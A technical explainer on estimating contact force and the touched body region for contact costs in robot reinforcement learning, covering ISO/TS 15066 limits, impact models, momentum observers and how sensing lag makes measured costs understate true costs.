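# Estimating contact force and the contacted body region from robot sensors during learning

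## Contact costs and the measurements they need

A contact cost is a numerical penalty that a training program gives a robot for pressing or striking a person. It is used in reinforcement learning, where a robot tries actions, receives a numerical reward for how well they turn out, and gradually adjusts its policy, the rule that turns sensor readings into actions. A robot learning to hand over tools or help someone into a coat will bump into people, and it needs the contact cost to learn to be gentle because a reward for finishing the task doesn't teach that. The size of the penalty should depend on how hard the contact was and which part of the body was touched, because a push that a shoulder tolerates can injure a face.

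Robots estimate contact force from joint torques, a wrist force sensor or a pressure-sensitive skin, and they estimate the touched body part from cameras. These estimates are late and noisy, and the estimated body part is sometimes wrong. It therefore helps to distinguish the true cost, which is based on the actual force and body part, from the measured cost, which is based on the estimates. The learning algorithm receives only the measured cost. A policy is under-penalized if the measured cost it trained on is, on average, lower than the true cost of its behavior. Such a policy can stay within its safety budget according to the measured cost while hitting people harder than its designers intended.

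### Learning under a cost budget

Contact costs usually enter training through constrained reinforcement learning. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, set out the standard form. At each time step $t$ of an episode (one attempt at the task) the robot receives a reward $r_t$ and a nonnegative cost $c_t$. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected sum of rewards over an episode under policy $\pi$, and $J_C(\pi)$ for the expected sum of costs. The designer picks a budget $d$, and the algorithm looks for

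$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

Many algorithms replace the constraint with a penalty. They maximize $J_R - \lambda (J_C - d)$ and raise the multiplier $\lambda$ while the estimated cost exceeds the budget $d$.

The budget limits only the average cost. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that has zero cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, so it satisfies a budget of 25, although one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, also notes that a budget on expected cost guarantees nothing about any single run. So even with perfect sensors, a policy may occasionally strike someone hard and still meet its constraint.

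### Four measurements behind one number

To calculate the cost of a contact, the training program needs the force, the body region, the duration and, where pressure matters, the area over which the force spreads.

A contact cost should account for area as well as force, because the same force produces more pressure on a smaller area. *GentleHumanoid* (2025) describes a humanoid robot that learns to yield when it touches people, with training that caps its forces at a threshold between 5 and 15 N. On a patch of half a centimetre by half a centimetre, 15 N produces 60 N/cm², half the usual pressure limit for the chest. A fingertip and a padded forearm that press with the same force should therefore incur different costs.

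Duration matters because tissue tolerates a brief load better than a sustained one. This complicates learning because, at the moment of peak force, it is still unclear whether the contact will end in a few milliseconds or become a sustained press. A program can handle this by applying one limit to the first part of the contact and a stricter one to the rest.

The body region needs the most care because it can mean either the part of the robot that touched, such as the forearm link, or the part of the person that was touched, such as the chest. Joint torques and tactile skins can identify the robot part, but their signals carry almost no information about whether the forearm met a chest or a face. For that, the robot needs a camera or some other way to track the person's pose. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues,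 2024) describes a system that slows a robot arm before a possible contact. It uses a separate threshold for each pair of robot link and human body part, since an edged link does more damage than a blunt one. According to the paper, a method without knowledge of the human pose has to assume the worst case. For a learner, that would mean penalizing every touch as though it had landed on the most sensitive region.

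### Where the limits come from

Most work on this subject takes its contact limits from ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. The second edition of ISO 10218-2, *Robotics* (2025), absorbed most of the specification's requirements, and its Annex M now contains the contact limits. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the limits are unchanged. The annex is informative, meaning that it provides guidance and not requirements.

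The specification gives each body region a force limit and a pressure limit, which come from different sources. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance, prints the full table with notes on its origin. The pressure limits come from a pain study that DGUV commissioned, described in *Pressure pain thresholds* (Melia, Geissler and colleagues, 2019). The researchers pressed a plunger against 29 body sites of 100 healthy adults (57 of them men) aged 18 to 66, three times at each site and in random order. A pressure-sensitive film under the plunger recorded local peaks, which an average over the whole contact surface would hide. The pain threshold is the point at which a feeling of pressure turns into pain. The limit for each site is the third quartile of the subjects' thresholds, so contact exactly at the limit will hurt about three in four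 people at least slightly.

The force limits come from a review of 180 literature sources. They mark the onset of injuries milder than the lowest grade of the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a medical ranking of injury severity. Zanella and colleagues trace both kinds of limit partly to the pain study, but DGUV's account is closer to the source. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, also report that the existing limits came from a literature survey and had not been verified by experiments on people. A cost based on force therefore has weaker empirical support than one based on pressure, although force is much easier for a robot to estimate.

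Both sets of limits apply to quasi-static contact, meaning a sustained press or clamping. The specification doubles them for transient contact, an impact shorter than half a second from which the body part can recoil. DGUV calls the factor of two conservative because the literature behind it mostly supports larger multipliers. The specification gives no multiplier for the skull, forehead and face, and DGUV advises integrators to lay out the workplace so that the robot cannot contact the head. A learning program still needs a limit in case the robot touches a face, and the cautious choice is the undoubled quasi-static limit of 65 N.

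The table lists DGUV's force and pressure limits for four body regions, with DGUV's multiplier applied in the transient column. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) gives the stiffness, which is how strongly a region resists compression, and the effective mass, which is how much of the body moves with the region.

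| Body region | Quasi-static force limit (N) | Transient force limit (N) | Quasi-static peak pressure limit (N/cm²) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | no multiplier | 110 | 75 | 4.4 |
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 120–170 | 25 | 40 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 280 | 190–300 | 75 | 0.6 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 320 | 180–190 | 40 | 2 |

A contact fails the test if it exceeds either the force limit or the pressure limit. On the breastbone, these limits are 140 N and 120 N/cm², so an evenly spread force reaches both at once if it covers about 1.2 cm². Over a smaller area, the force reaches the pressure limit first, and a robot that measures only force will miss pressure violations below 140 N.

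The half-second rule does not always separate the two contact types clearly. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, show that the specification defines transient contact sometimes by its short duration and sometimes by the person's freedom to recoil. These criteria usually agree, but they conflict when a robot traps a hand against a table and, like most modern arms, detects the collision and backs off within a fraction of a second. The limit for the hand is then 280 N if the contact is classified by duration, but 140 N if it is classified by freedom to recoil. The choice of criterion can therefore change the contact cost of the same blow by 140 N, before any sensor error. Freedom to recoil probably makes more than a twofold difference to injury risk. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments with edged objects in which critical skin injuries appeared at 5 to 20 times higher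 impact speeds when the body part was free to move.

These limits also come from a standard for working adults in industry, and ISO excludes service robots, consumer products and places open to the public from its scope. A household robot that trains on the chest limit therefore uses a value that was not set for children or frail people. The limits may change, too. ISO marked the 2016 specification for revision in June 2025, and work on a successor devoted to biomechanical thresholds began the same month, according to *Collaborative Safety*, an entry in the project list of the German standards body DIN. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* reports that researchers have measured impact limits on human subjects and submitted them to the standards committees for the next revision.

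### A model of the impact

A contact cost needs the force as well as a limit. For a free impact, a short calculation gives a useful estimate of that force. ISO/TS 15066 models the collision as two masses with a spring between them, and Zanella and colleagues explain the steps.

The robot has effective mass $m_R$ and approaches at speed $v$. The body region has effective mass $m_H$ and is at rest. A spring of stiffness $k$ stands for the tissue between them. As the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up, until at maximum compression both move at the same speed. Momentum is conserved, so that common speed is

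$$v_* = \frac{m_R}{m_R + m_H}\, v.$$

The kinetic energy of the pair is now lower than before the impact, and the spring holds the difference:

$$\tfrac12 m_R v^2 - \tfrac12 (m_R + m_H) v_*^2 = \tfrac12 \mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}.$$

The quantity $\mu$ is the reduced mass. It is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A spring that exerts a force $F$ stores the energy $F^2/2k$, and setting this equal to $\tfrac12 \mu v^2$ yields the peak force

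$$F_{\text{peak}} = v \sqrt{\mu k}.$$

The same relation, solved for $v$, turns a force limit into a speed limit. The duration follows from the motion of the spring. Its compression $x$ obeys $\mu \ddot{x} = -kx$, so it rises and falls as half a sine wave, and the contact ends when $x$ returns to zero, after

$$T = \pi \sqrt{\mu / k}.$$

Stiffer tissue makes the blow harder and shorter. Speed raises the force but leaves the duration alone.

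The robot's effective mass is the mass that the arm presents along the direction of contact, and it changes with the arm's posture. ISO/TS 15066 approximates it as the payload plus half the mass of all moving parts. For a Franka Emika arm, Kirschner and colleagues get 5.5 kg from this rule and 2.9 kg from the arm's full dynamics. The effective mass of a human chest is 40 kg because much of the trunk moves with it, while a hand can recoil with little of the rest of the body.

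If an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg strikes a standing person's chest at 1.33 m/s, a brisk walking pace, and the chest has an effective mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm, the reduced mass is $160/44 \approx 3.64$ kg. The peak force is $1.33 \times \sqrt{3.64 \times 25{,}000} \approx 400$ N, and the pulse lasts $\pi\sqrt{3.64/25{,}000} \approx 0.038$ s. At the peak, after 19 ms, the chest has compressed by about 16 mm. The person can step back and the contact is far shorter than half a second, so it is transient on either reading of the specification. The limit is therefore 280 N, and the true excess is 120 N. The force stays above the limit for only about 19 ms. If the contact spreads evenly over more than about 1.7 cm², the pressure remains below the doubled limit for the breastbone, and the cost depends only on force.

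The same swing of the robot's arm has very different consequences elsewhere on the body. At 1.33 m/s the formula gives roughly 530 N on the face, eight times its limit. It gives about 310 N on the lower arm and about 260 N on the hand, both just within the transient limits, because these light parts move when struck. If the hand lies on a table and cannot move, the force on it rises to about 730 N. Zanella and colleagues model this case by letting $m_H$ go to infinity, so that $\mu$ becomes the robot's full 4 kg. Pinning the chest against a wall adds only 5 percent to the force, because the chest is already ten times heavier than the robot's arm.

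Kirschner and colleagues tested the formula by driving four commercial arms into a measuring device with springs that imitate human tissue, at speeds for which the formula predicts exactly the transient limit. They measured 228 to 427 N for the hand, where the prediction was 280 N, and 147 to 444 N for the back, where it was 420 N. Part of the spread reflects the robots' own reactions to the collision. The device also could not recoil as a standing person can, which makes this a harder test of the model than a free blow to the chest would be. But errors of more than 100 N in both directions are too large to dismiss. The stiffness values are uncertain as well. Behrens and Zimmermann note that nobody had checked them experimentally, and their own data show tissue that is soft at first and then stiffens, whereas the model assumes constant stiffness. The example therefore takes 400 N as the actual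 force by stipulation, so any gap between its true cost and its measured cost comes from the sensing.

### From force to cost

Let $F$ be the peak force of a contact and $L$ the limit for the body region and the type of contact. Designers have three simple ways to turn them into a cost:

$$c_{\text{linear}} = F, \qquad c_{\text{hinge}} = \max(0,\, F - L), \qquad c_{\text{indicator}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } F > L \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

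For the blow to the chest, the linear, hinge and indicator costs are 400, 120 and 1. The first two are in newtons and the third is a count of violations, so a budget $d$ chosen for one cost can't be reused for another. Each formula here counts a contact once, at its peak force. A program that summed the hinge cost over every sensor reading would count this blow about 19 times at 1,000 readings per second, and its total would depend on the sampling rate.

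The linear cost ignores the limit, and therefore the body region, unless the designer divides by $L$. It also penalizes acceptable touches, which is a drawback for a robot whose job involves touching people. The hinge cost is zero below the limit and grows with the severity of the violation above it. The indicator cost is common in benchmarks. In the simulated running tasks that Tetteh and Fleming use, for example, it is one at each step on which the robot exceeds a speed threshold. It is easy to interpret, but it penalizes a blow of 290 N as much as one of 600 N. The three costs also respond differently to sensor noise, and the hinge and indicator costs depend on identifying the body region correctly.

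Suppose a designer chooses the hinge cost and a budget of 25 N per episode, and every measurement is exact. A policy that delivers the blow to the chest in one episode out of ten, and otherwise stays within the limits, has an expected cost of 12 N, well within the budget. It could deliver the blow in one episode out of five and still satisfy the constraint.

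## Estimating external torque from the robot's joints

When a robot arm strikes a chest, the reaction force travels through the links and loads the joints. The arm's controller calculates the torque each joint needs for the current motion and compares it with the torque the joint carries. It treats the difference as external torque, meaning torque caused by outside contact. The method works for contacts almost anywhere along the arm and needs no skin or wrist sensor. Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), in *Robot Collisions*, a survey of such methods, report that KUKA and Franka Emika have built it into commercial arms.

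### The arm's equation of motion

For an arm with $n$ joints, let the vector $q$ hold the joint angles, $\dot q$ their velocities and $\ddot q$ their accelerations. The arm obeys

$$M(q)\,\ddot q + C(q,\dot q)\,\dot q + g(q) + \tau_F = \tau_m + \tau_{\text{ext}}.$$

Each row is a torque balance for one joint. The inertia matrix $M(q)$ determines the torque needed to accelerate the arm, and it changes with posture because an outstretched arm is harder to swing than a folded one. The term $C(q,\dot q)\,\dot q$ contains the centrifugal and Coriolis torques that moving joints exert on one another, $g(q)$ is the torque due to gravity, and $\tau_F$ is friction. The right side contains the motor torque $\tau_m$ and the external torque $\tau_{\text{ext}}$.

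The obvious approach is to solve for the external torque:

$$\tau_{\text{ext}} = M(q)\,\ddot q + C(q,\dot q)\,\dot q + g(q) + \tau_F - \tau_m.$$

The controller has a model of the inertia, gravity and friction, and it measures the motor torque and the joint angles. It also needs the joint acceleration, but most arms have no accelerometers, so it would have to differentiate the measured angle twice, and each differentiation amplifies noise. Suppose the angle readings come every millisecond and have independent errors of about 0.00001 rad. An acceleration computed from three consecutive readings then has an error of about $\sqrt6 \times 10^{-5} / 10^{-6} \approx 24$ rad/s². At a joint that moves an inertia of 1 kg·m², this produces a torque error of about 24 N·m, as much as a push of nearly 50 N half a metre from the axis.

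Smoothing the acceleration removes much of the noise but delays the estimate. In *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors*, Mohammad, Piosik and colleagues (2025) simulated this trade-off for a robot whose three legs carry a single platform. Differentiating the joint angles twice and then filtering out everything above 20 Hz left an error of 9 percent of the measurement range. Combining the angle readings with data from an accelerometer and a gyroscope on the platform reduced the error to below 1.2 percent. Their robot needs only one such pair of sensors, but an ordinary arm would need several along its links.

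### Momentum in place of acceleration

The momentum observer gets around the problem by tracking the arm's momentum, which depends only on velocity. Mamedov and Mikhel (2020), in *Practical Aspects of Model-Based Collision Detection*, trace it to earlier work on detecting failed motors. The generalized momentum is

$$p = M(q)\,\dot q,$$

which for a single joint is just its inertia times its angular velocity. By the product rule, $\dot p = M\ddot q + \dot M \dot q$. The equation of motion supplies $M\ddot q$, and for the standard choice of $C$ the identity $\dot M = C + C^{T}$ holds. Substituting both makes the terms in $C\dot q$ cancel and leaves

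$$\dot p = \tau_m + \tau_{\text{ext}} - \beta, \qquad \beta = g(q) + \tau_F - C^{T}(q,\dot q)\,\dot q.$$

The acceleration has dropped out. Everything in $\beta$ comes from the model, the joint angles and the velocities.

The observer now predicts the momentum and compares the prediction with the momentum computed from the measured velocity. Write $\hat p$ for the prediction, $\hat\beta$ for the model's value of $\beta$, and $r$ for the residual, which is the observer's output. The prediction starts at the true momentum and evolves as though the residual were the external torque:

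$$\dot{\hat p} = \tau_m - \hat\beta + r, \qquad r = K\,(p - \hat p).$$

Here $K$ is the gain, a positive number for each joint. Integrating the prediction gives the form that a controller can run:

$$r(t) = K\left[\,p(t) - p(0) - \int_0^t \left(\tau_m - \hat\beta + r\right) ds \right].$$

At each time step, the controller reads the joint angles, velocities and torques, adds that step's contribution to the integral, subtracts the integral from the current momentum and multiplies the result by $K$. Mamedov and Mikhel's implementation took 0.028 ms per step on an ordinary laptop.

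To find out what the residual measures, differentiate it. If the model is exact, $\hat\beta = \beta$, and

$$\dot r = K\,(\dot p - \dot{\hat p}) = K\,(\tau_{\text{ext}} - r).$$

The residual moves toward the external torque at a speed proportional to the gap between them. Each joint's residual is therefore a first-order low-pass-filtered copy of that joint's external torque, so slow changes pass through and quick ones come out smaller and later. Without the $r$ inside the integral, the output would keep accumulating momentum and never settle at a torque. If a constant external torque $\tau_0$ suddenly appears, the residual follows $r(t) = \tau_0(1 - e^{-Kt})$. With a gain of 50 per second, it reaches 63 percent of the true value after 20 ms and 95 percent after 60 ms.

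The momentum observer has a separate filter for each joint, and the filter's speed does not depend on the arm's posture. Haddadin and colleagues compared this with an observer that tracks joint velocity. Its response to the same torque changed with posture, which makes it hard to tune. They also tested an observer that tracks the arm's energy. It is simpler to compute, but it missed a strong push on the stationary arm because a force does no work on an arm at rest. The momentum observer also works at rest, which is necessary for a contact cost because a stationary arm can still pin someone against a wall.

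### What else enters the residual

No model is exact. The observer has no means of separating contact from errors in the model or in the measured torque, so both enter the residual. If $\delta$ stands for the combined error, the residual obeys

$$\dot r = K\,(\tau_{\text{ext}} + \delta - r).$$

Friction is usually the largest part of $\delta$ when the torque measurement comes from the motor. Mamedov and Mikhel estimated about 34 N·m of friction in the first joint of a UR10e, an industrial arm that carries up to 10 kg, at a joint speed of 1 rad/s. They fitted a full model of the arm and tested it on a new motion. The root-mean-square torque error was 2.8 N·m in the first joint and 4.2 N·m in the second, falling to about 0.5 N·m in the last. For a contact 0.8 m from the second joint's axis, an error of 4.2 N·m corresponds to a force error of about 5 N. Friction also changes with temperature,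 load and wear, so a fitted model may become less accurate within a day.

A wrong payload value produces a steadier error. Haddadin and colleagues fixed a 2.4 kg mass to the end of an arm without entering it in the controller's model, and correctly estimated a constant force of about 23.5 N. If an operator forgot to enter the weight of a new tool of the same mass, that 23.5 N would be a false contact force. It would add to the estimate when the robot presses against something in one direction and subtract from it in the other. A wrong inertia value has a similar effect, but only while the arm accelerates.

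Hysteresis, where a reading depends on how the joint arrived at its current position, is harder to model. *ForceHarness* (2026) tested a Franka FR3, an arm with torque sensors in its joints. At rest, the force estimate fluctuates by only 0.03 to 0.05 N, but its zero point shifts by a few newtons with the direction of approach, joint friction during motion and the wrist angle. Part of the shift occurs because the controller holds the arm against its own friction. Letting the arm relax before each reading cut the median difference between consecutive readings from 1.07 N to 0.08 N, but a robot cannot stop to do this in the middle of a movement.

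Haddadin and colleagues also simulated the effect of individual sensor imperfections on one joint of a lightweight arm. The filters on the torque and velocity signals and the delay in the torque signal had the largest effects. The researchers left random noise out of that comparison because its effect depends strongly on the choice of filter.

An error of 5 N is small compared with a limit of 280 N but matters more for a light touch. The error can be positive or negative, so model error alone does not consistently make a measured cost too low.

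### Thresholds and the contacts they hide

Since the residual is almost never zero, the controller needs a threshold for deciding whether a contact has occurred. Haddadin and colleagues derive it from contact-free motion. They run the arm through a representative set of movements with nobody near it, record the largest absolute residual at each joint, and add a small margin:

$$\epsilon_i = \max_t |r_i(t)| + \epsilon_{\text{safe}}.$$

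The controller declares a contact when any joint's residual exceeds its threshold. The thresholds prevent most false alarms, but the controller misses every contact whose effect is no larger than the worst model error. In one of the paper's experiments, each threshold was 5 percent of the joint's maximum torque, which is 9 N·m at the two joints nearest the base. The paper describes these thresholds as rather sensitive, and they caused no false alarms anywhere in the workspace.

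The force that can go undetected below a torque threshold depends on the lever arm, the distance between the joint's axis and the line along which the force acts. A torque of 9 N·m corresponds to a force of 18 N with a lever arm of half a metre, but 90 N with one of 10 cm. A press of 80 N close to the base could therefore go undetected, although it exceeds the 65 N limit for the face. If the training program penalizes contact only after detecting it, that press would go unpenalized. Ren, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Collision Detection and Identification for Robot Manipulators based on Extended State Observer*, tested a similar case by letting an arm's elbow slowly close on a padded force sensor. With a threshold of 15 N·m, the controller detected the clamping at 48 N.

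Thresholds can be tighter if the robot always makes the same movements. Mamedov and Mikhel recommend thresholds 5 to 10 percent beyond the largest contact-free residual for a fixed task, and looser ones over the whole workspace for an arm that often gets new tasks. A learning robot fits the second case because its movements change with every policy update. Thresholds set under an early, slow policy may produce false alarms once the policy moves faster, and thresholds loose enough for every policy will miss more contacts.

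Some detectors filter the residual to remove slow model errors and the fastest noise, keeping only changes at the speed of a collision. Mamedov and Mikhel describe earlier work in which this filtering lowered the detection threshold fivefold and allowed collisions to be detected within 5 to 6 ms, although they could not reproduce the benefit on their own arm. Such a filter suits an emergency stop better than a contact cost because it distorts the magnitude of the estimated torque and suppresses sustained presses. A contact cost needs accurate magnitudes for both collisions and sustained presses.

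### Joint torque sensors, motor currents and low-cost arms

The quality of the residual depends heavily on where the torque is measured. Some arms have a torque sensor behind the gearbox of each joint, which measures the torque that reaches the link. The observer can use this reading in place of $\tau_m$, which removes motor and gearbox friction from the equation. *Enabling Scalable Kinesthetic Teaching via Observer-based Hand-guiding with Active Support* (2026) uses this form of the observer to let people guide an arm by hand, but still lists model errors and the observer's dynamics among the main limits on the force estimate.

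Cheaper arms infer the torque from the motor current. The controller multiplies the current by a motor constant, and *LETS* (2026) notes that the external-torque estimate depends directly on how well this constant is calibrated. Some of the current also goes to overcoming friction. *Sensorless Estimation of Contact Using Deep-Learning for Human-Robot Interaction* (Shan and Pham, 2023) adds that current signals are noisier than torque signals and that manufacturers' motor constants are sometimes imprecise. Its main concern is joints that have just stopped, which may still draw current to hold against friction. The amount depends on how the joint stopped and on how the other joints moved. On test movements with many interruptions, a conventional model of the paper's six-joint arm had errors of 3.9 to 9.6 percent of motor capacity, depending on the joint. A neural network that retained information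 about each joint's last movement reduced the range to 2.6 to 5.8 percent.

*FACTR 2* (2026) likewise trains a network to estimate external torque on inexpensive arms. Its evaluation uses the factory estimate from a Franka arm's joint torque sensors as ground truth during contact, which suggests that current-based sensing is still less accurate than joint torque sensing.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CoPRE*, aimed to detect weak contacts on such arms without a physical model. They trained a network on contact-free movements to predict the torque at each joint from earlier states and the motor commands. The network's input omits the three most recent measured states, because a contact that had already begun would alter them and bring the predicted torque closer to the measured torque. The program combines the differences between measured and predicted torque at all joints into an equivalent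 force at the end of the arm, giving less weight to joints that are noisy in free motion. It registers a contact when three consecutive force values exceed a threshold.

The researchers tested the method on an ARX L5 arm and on the right arm of a Unitree G1 humanoid. Each arm made 45 pushes at 2 to 6 cm/s against five stacks of books, which took between 1.5 and 5.5 N to start sliding. On the ARX arm, the method detected 74.1 percent of the contacts, while a detector adapted from *FACTR 2* and another based on a standard physical model detected none. On the G1, the method detected 82.2 percent, compared with 16.3 percent for the *FACTR 2* detector and 42.2 percent for the physical model. The method's detection rate reached 90 percent at 3.5 N on the ARX arm and at 5.5 N on the G1.

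These are small forces for arms without torque sensors, but the contacts are easier to detect than collisions because they last longer. When the researchers allowed 0.1 s for detection on the G1 instead of 0.5 s, the detection rate fell from 82.2 to 20.7 percent. The typical interval between samples was 32 ms on the ARX arm and 20 ms on the G1, so a 38 ms blow would span at most two samples on either robot, and the method needs three. The method could still detect the blow if the disturbance outlasted the contact, but nobody has tested this.

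The threshold still trades detection against false alarms. Allowing false alarms for 1 percent of the calibration time on the ARX arm, instead of none, raised detection to 95.6 percent, but it also raised the share of time in false alarm on new contact-free movements from 3.3 to 12.4 percent. Zhu and colleagues say they have not validated the equivalent force as a measurement. A training program could use the method to count touches, but not yet to compute a hinge cost, which needs a force in newtons.

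### How fast an observer can run

A higher gain makes the residual follow the external torque more closely, and the two become equal as the gain approaches infinity. Haddadin and colleagues simulated an arm hitting a human head at 2 m/s, with an exact model and no noise. The gain had to be at least 500 per second for the residual to rise almost immediately after contact. On their real arm, usable gains were between 25 and 75 per second, because noise, model errors and communication delays ruled out higher values.

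They then drove the real arm into the head of a crash-test dummy at 2 m/s and recorded the contact force with a fast external sensor. The contact lasted about 10 ms. The estimated external torque began to rise noticeably only about 5 ms after the force did, about halfway through the contact, and stayed high after the contact ended. The observer's filter explains only part of this lag. The arm also acts as a mechanical low-pass filter between the contact and the joint sensors, because its links and joints flex and its joints are much softer than the dummy's forehead. Raising the observer's gain can't remove that part of the delay.

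Mohammad and colleagues more recently got similar results when they varied the gain on their three-legged robot, which measures torque through motor current. They drove the robot into a fixed obstacle and also let it clamp the obstacle between its links. For each gain, they set the threshold at twice the largest estimate from fast motion without contact. They also applied a matching threshold to the estimated moment. The table gives the force thresholds and detection times.

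| Gain (per second) | Force threshold (N) | Platform collision (ms) | First-link collision (ms) | Second-link collision (ms) | Clamping (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 | 12 | 14 | 34 | 41 |
| 100 | 22 | 6 | 10 | 24 | 41 |
| 135 | 29 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 47 |
| 200 | 43 | 6 | 11 | missed | missed |
| 500 | 108 | 6 | missed | missed | missed |

Raising the gain from 20 to 100 per second lets the robot detect collisions sooner. Above 100, the amplified noise requires such a high threshold that the robot detects collisions no sooner and starts to miss contacts. With the accelerometer, which lets the controller solve the equation of motion directly, detection took 3 to 39 ms at a threshold of 29 N. The exact numbers come from an unusual robot with light moving parts. They also apply only to detection, which needs just the first few newtons of a contact, and measuring the peak force takes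 longer.

Mamedov and Mikhel found that a slow observer sometimes detects soft contacts sooner than a fast one. In a gentle collision with a person, the slower of two observers detected the contact 32 ms before the faster one because its threshold was lower. They suggest running both in parallel. A training program could also run both and use the faster one to estimate peaks.

Ren and colleagues changed the observer's structure. Their extended state observer treats the external torque as an additional unknown and estimates it together with the momentum. In a simulation with both designs tuned to similar noise, the momentum observer had a gain of 45 per second and took 55 ms to rise after a sudden torque, while the extended observer took 16 ms. When a real arm struck a volunteer's forearm at 0.9 and 0.5 m/s, the extended observer's residual took 30 and 20 ms, respectively, to reach its threshold.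 The joint torque itself lagged well behind the contact force, so a faster observer again could not remove the whole delay.

Observer gains remain low on some new robots. *Hold Before You Step* (2026) tuned a momentum observer to a gain of 30 per second, followed by a 0.1 s filter, for a humanoid that recovers from pushes. The observer triggered the robot's reaction 30 to 40 ms after the push, compared with 10 to 15 ms for a method that also uses inertial sensors.

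### The measured peak of a short blow

The filter equation determines how much of a blow's peak survives. Let the external torque follow half a sine wave with height $A$ and duration $T$, the shape that the spring model of an impact predicts. With $\omega = \pi/T$ and a residual that starts at zero, the solution during the contact is

$$r(t) = \frac{A K}{K^2 + \omega^2}\left(K \sin\omega t - \omega\cos\omega t + \omega e^{-Kt}\right).$$

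The residual rises while it is below the external torque and falls while it is above, so it peaks where the two curves cross. This peak comes after the external torque's peak and is always lower. Its height depends only on the product $KT$.

Joint torques convert linearly to a force at a known contact point, so the force estimate shrinks by the same percentage as the torque estimates if all joints have the same gain and the arm's posture barely changes during the contact. The next table applies the formula to a 10 ms pulse, as in the dummy test, and to the 38 ms blow to the chest, which has a true peak of 400 N.

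| Gain (per second) | Measured peak, 10 ms pulse | Measured peak, 38 ms pulse | Measured force on the chest (N) | Measured hinge cost (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14% | 41% | 163 | 0 |
| 50 | 25% | 61% | 245 | 0 |
| 75 | 35% | 73% | 292 | 12 |
| 100 | 42% | 80% | 321 | 41 |
| 500 | 86% | 99% | 395 | 115 |

With a gain of 50 per second, in the middle of the range that Haddadin and colleagues found usable, the estimated force on the chest peaks at 245 N, which is 35 N below the transient limit. The measured hinge and indicator costs are therefore both zero, although the true costs are 120 N and one violation. The estimate peaks 30 ms after first contact, 11 ms late, and a policy that samples the residual only occasionally may miss that peak. The gain would have to be almost 70 per second for this blow to count as a violation. The extended observer of Ren and colleagues, at the bandwidth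 they used on their real arm, would give a peak of about 345 N and a hinge cost of 65 N. The humanoid's tuning would reduce the estimated peak to roughly 55 N if its extra filter is also first-order.

The loss is greater for the shorter pulses on stiffer parts of the body. At the same gain of 50 per second, the 530 N blow to the face lasts 17 ms, and the filter measures it as about 200 N. This still exceeds the 65 N limit, but the measured excess is less than a third of the true excess. The filter loses almost none of the force of a sustained press after the first 60 ms, so it underestimates a brief, hard blow more than a slow press of the same force.

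The filter distorts some costs more than others. Integrating $\dot r = K(\tau_{\text{ext}} - r)$ from before the contact until the residual has died away shows that the residual and the external torque have the same time integral. The filter therefore spreads the impact over time but preserves its total impulse. A linear cost that sums the force over the whole episode would be right on average, as long as the sum continues after the contact ends, but a cost that depends on the peak force or on a force limit would not. Rearranging the equation gives $\tau_{\text{ext}} = r + \dot r/K$, which recovers the external torque exactly in theory, but differentiating the residual brings back the noise that the filter removed.

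All these percentages assume that the external torque reaches the joint sensors undistorted. In the impact direction that Haddadin and colleagues analyzed, their arm's joints had a combined stiffness of about 7 N/mm. The model chest, at 25 N/mm, is also stiffer than the joints, so some of the blow's peak will be lost in the arm before it reaches the observer. How much depends on the arm and its posture. Apart from model errors, which can raise or lower the reading, 245 N is therefore optimistic for an arm with this gain.

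## From joint torques to a contact point and a force

The 245 N estimate for the blow to the chest assumes that the contact's location on the arm is known. Without that location, joint torques do not determine the force, because a light push far from a joint and a hard push close to it can produce the same torque. Suppose a single joint carries an external torque of 30 N·m. If the contact is 0.3 m from the joint's axis, the force is 100 N. A program that wrongly places the contact at 0.6 m calculates 50 N, and one that places it at 0.15 m calculates 200 N.

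For a whole arm, the contact Jacobian $J_c$ takes the place of the lever arm. This matrix relates a force $F$ at the contact point to the torques it causes at the joints:

$$\tau_{\text{ext}} = J_c^{T} F.$$

Each joint gives one equation relating its torque to the contact force. The matrix in these equations depends on the measured joint angles and the unknown contact point. The program therefore has to find the point and the force together, and most methods start by narrowing the search to one link.

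### Finding the touched link

A force on one link reaches the base through every joint in between, while the joints farther out carry none of it. Haddadin and colleagues therefore look for the last joint whose residual $r_i$ exceeds its threshold $\epsilon_i$:

$$i_c = \max\{\, i : |r_i| > \epsilon_i \,\}.$$

The contact is on the link just beyond the farthest joint from the base whose residual crosses its threshold. The residuals at joints closer to the base need not all cross theirs. In one of the paper's experiments, a person stopped a moving seven-joint arm by hitting its fourth link with a hand. The residuals at joints 2 and 4 crossed their thresholds, but those at joints 1 and 3 did not because the force produced no torque about their axes. The rule correctly identified link 4.

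The rule picks the wrong link when the torque at the last loaded joint is below its threshold. In that experiment the thresholds were 9 N·m at joints 1 and 2, 4 N·m at joints 3 and 4, and 1.75 N·m at the last three. Suppose someone pushes on the forearm with 50 N, along a line 6 cm from the axis of joint 4 (the elbow) and 40 cm from the axis of joint 2 (in the shoulder). The push produces only 3 N·m at joint 4, below its threshold, but 20 N·m at joint 2. If the push doesn't load joint 3, the rule places the contact on link 2, in the upper arm. A program that then assumes a contact point 20 cm from the axis of joint 2 would calculate a force of 100 N, twice the actual force.

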